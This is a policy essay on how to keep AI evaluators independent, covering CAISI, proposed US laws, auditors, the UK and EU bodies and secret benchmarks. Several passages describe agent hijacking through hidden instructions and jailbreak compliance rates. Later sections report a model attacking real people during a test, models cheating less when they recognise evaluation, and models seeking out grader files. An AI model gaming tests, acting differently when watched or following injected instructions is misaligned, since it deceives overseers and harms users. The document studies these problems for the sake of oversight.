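The centre's best-known public reports are about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some measured ordinary abilities such as programming, and others measured security. To test for agent hijacking, for example, evaluators ask a model to do a harmless job, such as reading emails, and hide a malicious instruction in the material. They count how often the model follows it.

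Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow such instructions. When evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The centre also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Lutnick announced the results and warned that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted.

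Eric Hartford, who develops open AI models, called the report political and pointed out that it had found no spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's models. This is a fair criticism of the publicity, because a model that is easy to trick is a security problem for its users but is not evidence that the developer meant to harm them. The comparison with American models makes the report itself more useful, because it shows that those models also failed some of the time.

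A later report gives less reason to suspect that officials slanted the findings. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was probably then the most capable open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run. It judged the model similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyberattack ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

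The centre compared models that had attempted many different tasks by placing them on a common scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91 percent. The centre published error ranges with its estimates.

In its summary, NIST (2026) also said that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and other attacks better than the other Chinese open-weight models tested, but that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese products would have had little reason to publish the favourable results.

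The choice of targets was still openly political, since the administration's Action Plan ordered research on Chinese models. Chinese models also dominate the public reports for a practical reason. The centre can download open-weight models without anyone's permission, but it tests unreleased American models under agreements that protect companies' secrets. Such confidentiality does not always prevent publication, as in late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. If the centre now publishes mainly the weaknesses of foreign models, buyers may underestimate those of American models, even though every published number is correct.

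Khanna complained about a different gap, citing a report that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, which the Action Plan had told the centre to study. His letter also pointed to the centre's joint assessment with the British institute of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Joint work offers some protection, because the American government would find it awkward to suppress or change a result that British scientists also hold.

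### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross already had a role in managing it when he reportedly helped to halt its public reports.

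The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who remained anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

The administration has a practical case for the change. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Transformer's account of the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models supports this. The Commerce Department restricted exports of the two models after a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre had apparently tested the technology only days before, but its findings seem to have had little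 effect on the decision.

Closer ties could also help the centre work with the NSA on classified threats. Supporters told the Associated Press that such ties might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked for it to be better funded. Congress has considered bills that would write the centre's role into law and raise its budget, but the security and funding arguments for closer ties do not depend on a new law.

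These are good reasons to give the White House the centre's findings quickly, but not to let it control who else sees them. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. No one is reported to have changed a test result, and the known interventions involve the centre's staff, tasks and publications. But advisers who approve a model's release would be embarrassed if the centre reported that the model was dangerous, and under the new arrangement they also supervise the people who write those reports.

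CAISI's acting director has another full-time job. The centre holds no regular public meetings on the models it tests, whereas the FDA was able to use a public meeting to get around the White House in 2020. CAISI's reporting line to the White House is informal, so outsiders have no document setting out who can hold back an assessment or on what grounds.

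## Designs for independent AI evaluation

No law stops the Commerce Department from replacing the head of the US AI testing centre, changing the centre's tasks or holding back its reports. Members of Congress, European lawmakers and several non-profit groups have designed arrangements that might protect AI evaluators better. The designs differ in who appoints the evaluators, who pays them, who chooses what they test, who approves their reports, and whether anyone can make a company hand over a model.

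### Writing the US centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish the centre in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

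A statute would prevent a Commerce Secretary from abolishing the centre or ignoring its legal duties. But the centre would stay inside NIST, where the department could still replace its director and, unless the law forbade it, read its reports before release. Congress would also have to appropriate the money separately each year, and $20 million is only about a quarter of the British institute's budget. The hiring cap could be more damaging than it looks, because an evaluator without enough specialists has to borrow them from an intelligence agency or from the companies it tests.

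The bill has made little progress since. By 17 September, the House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass the bill before a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, has proposed putting more distance between the experts and the department. The laboratory would be a federally funded research centre, a separate organisation that works for one agency under a long-term agreement. Its scientists would not be civil servants whom the Secretary could reassign. But the department would still pay for the laboratory, and one of its tasks would be to support export promotion, which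 conflicts with publishing the flaws of American models.

### A regulator in the Commerce Department

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Obernolte and fellow Republican Scott Franklin introduced the original version in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version required independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, which contains no binding federal safety standards.

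Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both this bill and FRONTIER leave the testing to private verification organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model, and the testing centre could make companies keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

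All three regulators would be exposed to political pressure through appointments. Because they would make binding decisions, the President could probably dismiss their heads at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*, even if Congress wrote protections into the law. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary would also decide whether to allow a model's release, using tests by officials in the same department. A Secretary who had already decided to approve a model would have a reason to want reassuring results. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from Third Way, a centrist think tank that supports mandatory reviews, warns that politicised decisions might even let more dangerous models onto the market.

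Elected officials should be able to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the Secretary should remain part of the decision. Congress could require the evaluators to publish their finding, with dangerous details removed, when the Secretary announces the decision. Voters could then see whether the two disagreed, as they could in 2011 when the FDA commissioner published her disagreement over Plan B.

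### Private auditors and who assigns them

Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has told leading AI developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If each developer picks its own auditor, the arrangement will have the same weakness as European car approval, where manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that test their cars.

A company can keep a lot of control over an outside review of its safety work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of a safety report for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but they worked only from Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic has since announced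 wider access for outside evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the new approach will create meaningful oversight.

Because METR is open about the veto, readers can take it into account. The larger problem is that readers would not normally hear of a vetoed review, so the published reviews could look more favourable than the full set. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, made a broader objection in a letter to senators, arguing that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow and that audits should be mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026).

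Moving evaluation outside government does not keep politics out either. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some private evaluators for their links to effective altruism. NIST employees raised the same complaint about Paul Christiano in 2024. An administration that disliked an evaluator's views could leave it off a list of approved auditors without disputing any of its results.

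The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) offers the most developed answer to the problem of companies choosing their own auditors. It proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each company. The proposal treats private auditors as a partial substitute for independent agencies, because recent Supreme Court decisions have limited federal agencies' independence and expertise.

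Neutral assignment is the best part of this plan. An auditor who expects the next job from the clearinghouse has less reason to please the company than one who hopes the company will rehire them. The plan also goes further than American accounting, one of its models, where a national board inspects the auditors of public companies but each company still chooses and pays its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and accreditation would be part of the answer. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and might gain from a formal system.

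The opt-in fee is the weak part because a company that disliked its auditor could stop paying. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so whoever appointed its leaders could influence accreditation. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* instead proposes a shared fund run by an independent non-profit, with published criteria for assessors and a list of approved methods. This would reduce the government's influence, but the fund would still depend on companies' willingness to contribute.

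Badly designed outside assessments can also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that assessments could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. For example, a certificate for a narrow test might help a company in court after its model caused damage that the test did not cover.

### The British institute inside a ministry

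The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, and it has relied on agreements with developers to test their models. Ministers control its budget and remit. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The American centre's name also dropped "Safety" four months later.

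UK AISI is therefore formally about as exposed to political pressure as its American counterpart, but it has more money and publishes a great deal. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of research covering more than 30 advanced systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported in December that models were becoming harder to monitor in several ways, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

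The institute has also published an investigation of a failure in its own testing. During a cyberattack evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test by tampering with software they might use. Three months later, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) described what went wrong. An institute that was mainly protecting its reputation or its access to Anthropic's models would have had reasons not to publish it.

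This is good evidence that the institute is independent in practice, but that independence depends on ministers' choice not to interfere. They would be more tempted to interfere if the institute found a serious fault in the product of a company that was about to invest heavily in Britain.

### The European AI Office and its scientific panel

The European AI Office has much stronger powers. It belongs to the European Commission, which employs its staff and decides its priorities within the limits of the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines on companies that refuse, of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

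Under the Act's companion code of practice, developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" should give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). This removes one cost, although a developer may still have some say over who the evaluators are.

A scientific panel advises the office. The Commission selects its members, who must be independent of AI developers, publish their interests and take no instructions from anyone in their panel work. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to.

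The alert would still have been useful in the emissions scandal. Senior Commission officials said afterwards that nobody had told them about a suspicious car, and a formal alert would make that excuse difficult. The Commission would find alerts much harder to ignore if it also had to publish each one, perhaps after a delay for security.

The AI Office is most exposed to pressure from the rest of the Commission, and its legal powers over companies do not protect its staff from their own commissioners. The Commission wants a successful European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. It previously accepted an on-road emissions limit for diesel cars that was double the official limit.

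### Committees that write AI standards

European and international committees write general methods and do not test particular models. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the AI Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing them. International AI standards are the work of SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, which handled Microsoft's document format. One of SC 42's standards, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI but does not set a test for how dangerous a model is.

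National bodies send the experts and vote on the texts, while the experts' employers usually pay for their time. Large companies can pay for more expert time than universities or consumer groups can. As in the earlier disputes at ISO, pressure is therefore more likely to come through membership and expertise than through dismissals.

The European standards matter more than most voluntary ones. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. The Act lets the providers of most "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide on loans or benefits, assess themselves, although Fortune describes these checks as external. A weak standard could therefore allow a weak system onto the market without any outsider examining it.

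Committees also work slowly. JTC 21 missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025. The Commission can write its own specifications if the committees fail. This prevents a group of companies from blocking the rules by delay, but it gives the Commission more control over the technical text.

The table compares the designs. For the American proposals, the entries on appointment and publication describe the rules that would apply unless Congress wrote a special one.

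| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who clears reports | Power to obtain models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre under the House bill | Commerce Department | Congress | Congress and the department | Commerce Department | None reported |
| New Commerce regulator | President or Commerce Secretary | Congress | Congress and the regulator | Commerce Department | Strongest in the SAFE draft, with evaluators inside companies |
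| Clearinghouse | Government oversees it; it assigns the auditors | Companies that opt in | Clearinghouse standards | Depends on the rules Congress writes | Only over companies that take part, unless another law requires audits |
| UK institute | Science ministry | Science ministry | Ministers | Science ministry | None; it relies on agreements |
| European AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | AI Act and the Commission | European Commission | Yes, backed by fines |
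| Standards committees | National bodies | Members and experts' employers | Commission requests or members' votes | Members' votes | None; they do not test models |

### Secret questions and published methods

NIST could publish everything about the candidates for AES, because a good cipher stays secure as long as the key is secret. AI evaluators cannot be as open about their tests. Developers train models on huge collections of text. Published questions can end up in that text, even by accident, and a model that has already seen the answers may score well without being able to do the task. Some questions are also dangerous to publish, such as those that test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

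In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that keeps the questions secret while publishing most of the rest. NIST (2026) describes how the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE, works:

1. An organisation with expertise in a field submits a set of data that nobody else can see, and a useful task to perform on it.
2. Developers volunteer their models.
3. NIST runs every model on the same data in a closed environment and scores them all in the same way.
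4. NIST publishes each model's name, the task, the scoring method, the score and a measure of its uncertainty.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three initial tests. In the first, models interpret images from quantum dots, tiny structures that confine single electrons, over 641 trials. The second has 10,000 trials on images of human genetic variants, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public emergencies in pictures. Anyone can download the test plans.

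Publishing the scoring method lets outsiders find value judgements hidden in a ranking. The emergency test uses a detection cost function, which combines missed events and false alarms into one number. Suppose model A misses 2 percent of emergencies and raises false alarms on 10 percent of harmless pictures, while model B misses 5 percent and raises false alarms on 2 percent. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the costs are:

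- A: 10 × 2 + 10 = 30
- B: 10 × 5 + 2 = 52

In that case, Model A is better. If the two errors count equally, A's error total is 12 and B's is 7, so B is better. Anyone who knows the weights can dispute them without seeing the pictures.

AITE also limits officials' discretion by testing models in the order they arrive. NIST has more discretion over the data, because in the early phases it will choose providers partly by how easy their tests are to add and how useful it expects those tests to be.

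Outsiders still have to trust that NIST's hidden questions are sound and unchanged. An evaluator could reduce the need for trust by giving a second institution a copy of the questions, publishing old questions after replacing them, or publishing a digital fingerprint of the test file before testing the first model. If someone later altered a question, the file would no longer match the fingerprint.

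The platform is a modest example, since its tasks have little to do with dangerous abilities, participation is voluntary, and it opened with results from a single model. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns that performance on the platform's few tasks may not carry over to others. But it shows that an evaluator can keep its questions secret while publishing its rules. By contrast, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose even the measures in its own voluntary framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

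Secrecy is also harder to challenge in a field that changes as fast as AI. A chemical test for battery acid was still useful after a year in an attic, but an AI model may have a successor within months. An official who wants to suppress an assessment may therefore only need to delay it until customers have switched to the next model.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes two ways this can mislead an evaluator. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or it may appear more cooperative than it would be in normal use.

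The problem has grown quickly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The model did not necessarily behave differently in all of those cases, because a model can notice that a situation might be a test and still act normally.

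Anthropic used a stricter measure, examining the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice. It found such signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about how large the influence was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to trust the rest of the safety results.

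A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour may change when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice describes the results as very tentative. Such findings can also become outdated quickly. Only four days earlier, peralice had reported that models did not respond in this way.

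In its effect on measurement, this behaviour resembles a defeat device. In both cases, the system being tested responds to signs of a test, the result is too favourable, and repeating the same test does not reveal the error. If the 34 percent figure was typical of ordinary use, a regulator who relied on the 7 percent figure would underestimate cheating there by a factor of almost five.

Responsibility is harder to assign here than in the Volkswagen case. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the official test, and regulators could eventually make them explain it, but evaluation awareness can develop without anyone designing it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes it rising from 1 or 2 percent in one Anthropic model to 20.6 percent in experimental models trained by rewarding successful behaviour. Some of these models searched for the files that would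 grade them. A model rewarded for satisfying a grader may learn to look for one. In that case, investigators would find no hidden instruction in the code, and the developer may honestly be unable to say when the behaviour changes.

Developers still have some responsibility. A developer that knows its model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, and publishes the test results without saying so, is misleading the public much as a carmaker would be by doing the same. Evaluators can reasonably ask each developer what it has measured and what it did about the results.

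Road tests exposed Volkswagen because they took the cars out of the laboratory. AI evaluators can similarly make their tests look more like ordinary work or study records of real use. They can also alter a model's internal activity so that it is less inclined to think it is being tested, which has no close equivalent for cars. Hobbhahn reports that suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while strengthening it had the opposite effect. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, not only its answers. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument is sound. The need for internal access makes the power to compel it more important, because a company that controls access can offer the kind that reveals least.

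Models can also mistake real targets for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did in the British institute's July incident. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing the targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as serious evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

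### The cost of several evaluators

Several evaluators could check one another, but each would need secure computers, its own secret test questions and specialists who could earn far more at AI companies. Dividing a small budget among them might produce several weak bodies. Companies could also give early access to whichever evaluator had the easiest tests and quote only the favourable results. Similarly, European carmakers could withdraw an application in one country and apply in another.

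Giving every recognised evaluator a legal right of access would remove most of that advantage, as would requiring evaluators to share their results. A second evaluator can also catch what the first misses. An American university and a Californian regulator exposed emissions cheating in cars that European authorities had approved.

A more serious objection is that independence may change little if nobody has to act on the findings. Europe's Joint Research Centre was free to publish its finding that diesel cars exceeded the emissions limit on the road, but the cars stayed on sale. An honest, well-funded AI evaluator could likewise be ignored if it had no legal powers. Its reports might still influence customers, insurers and courts, but only if companies let it test their models.

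Those powers would make the evaluator harder to keep independent in the United States. A body that can block a product attracts much more pressure than one that only measures it, and Congress probably could not protect the head of a body with that power from dismissal. Congress might avoid this problem by letting a regulator demand the models and make the decisions while a separate laboratory ran the tests. The laboratory would then depend on the regulator for access to the models, so the law would have to stop the regulator from withholding any whose test results it did not want to see.
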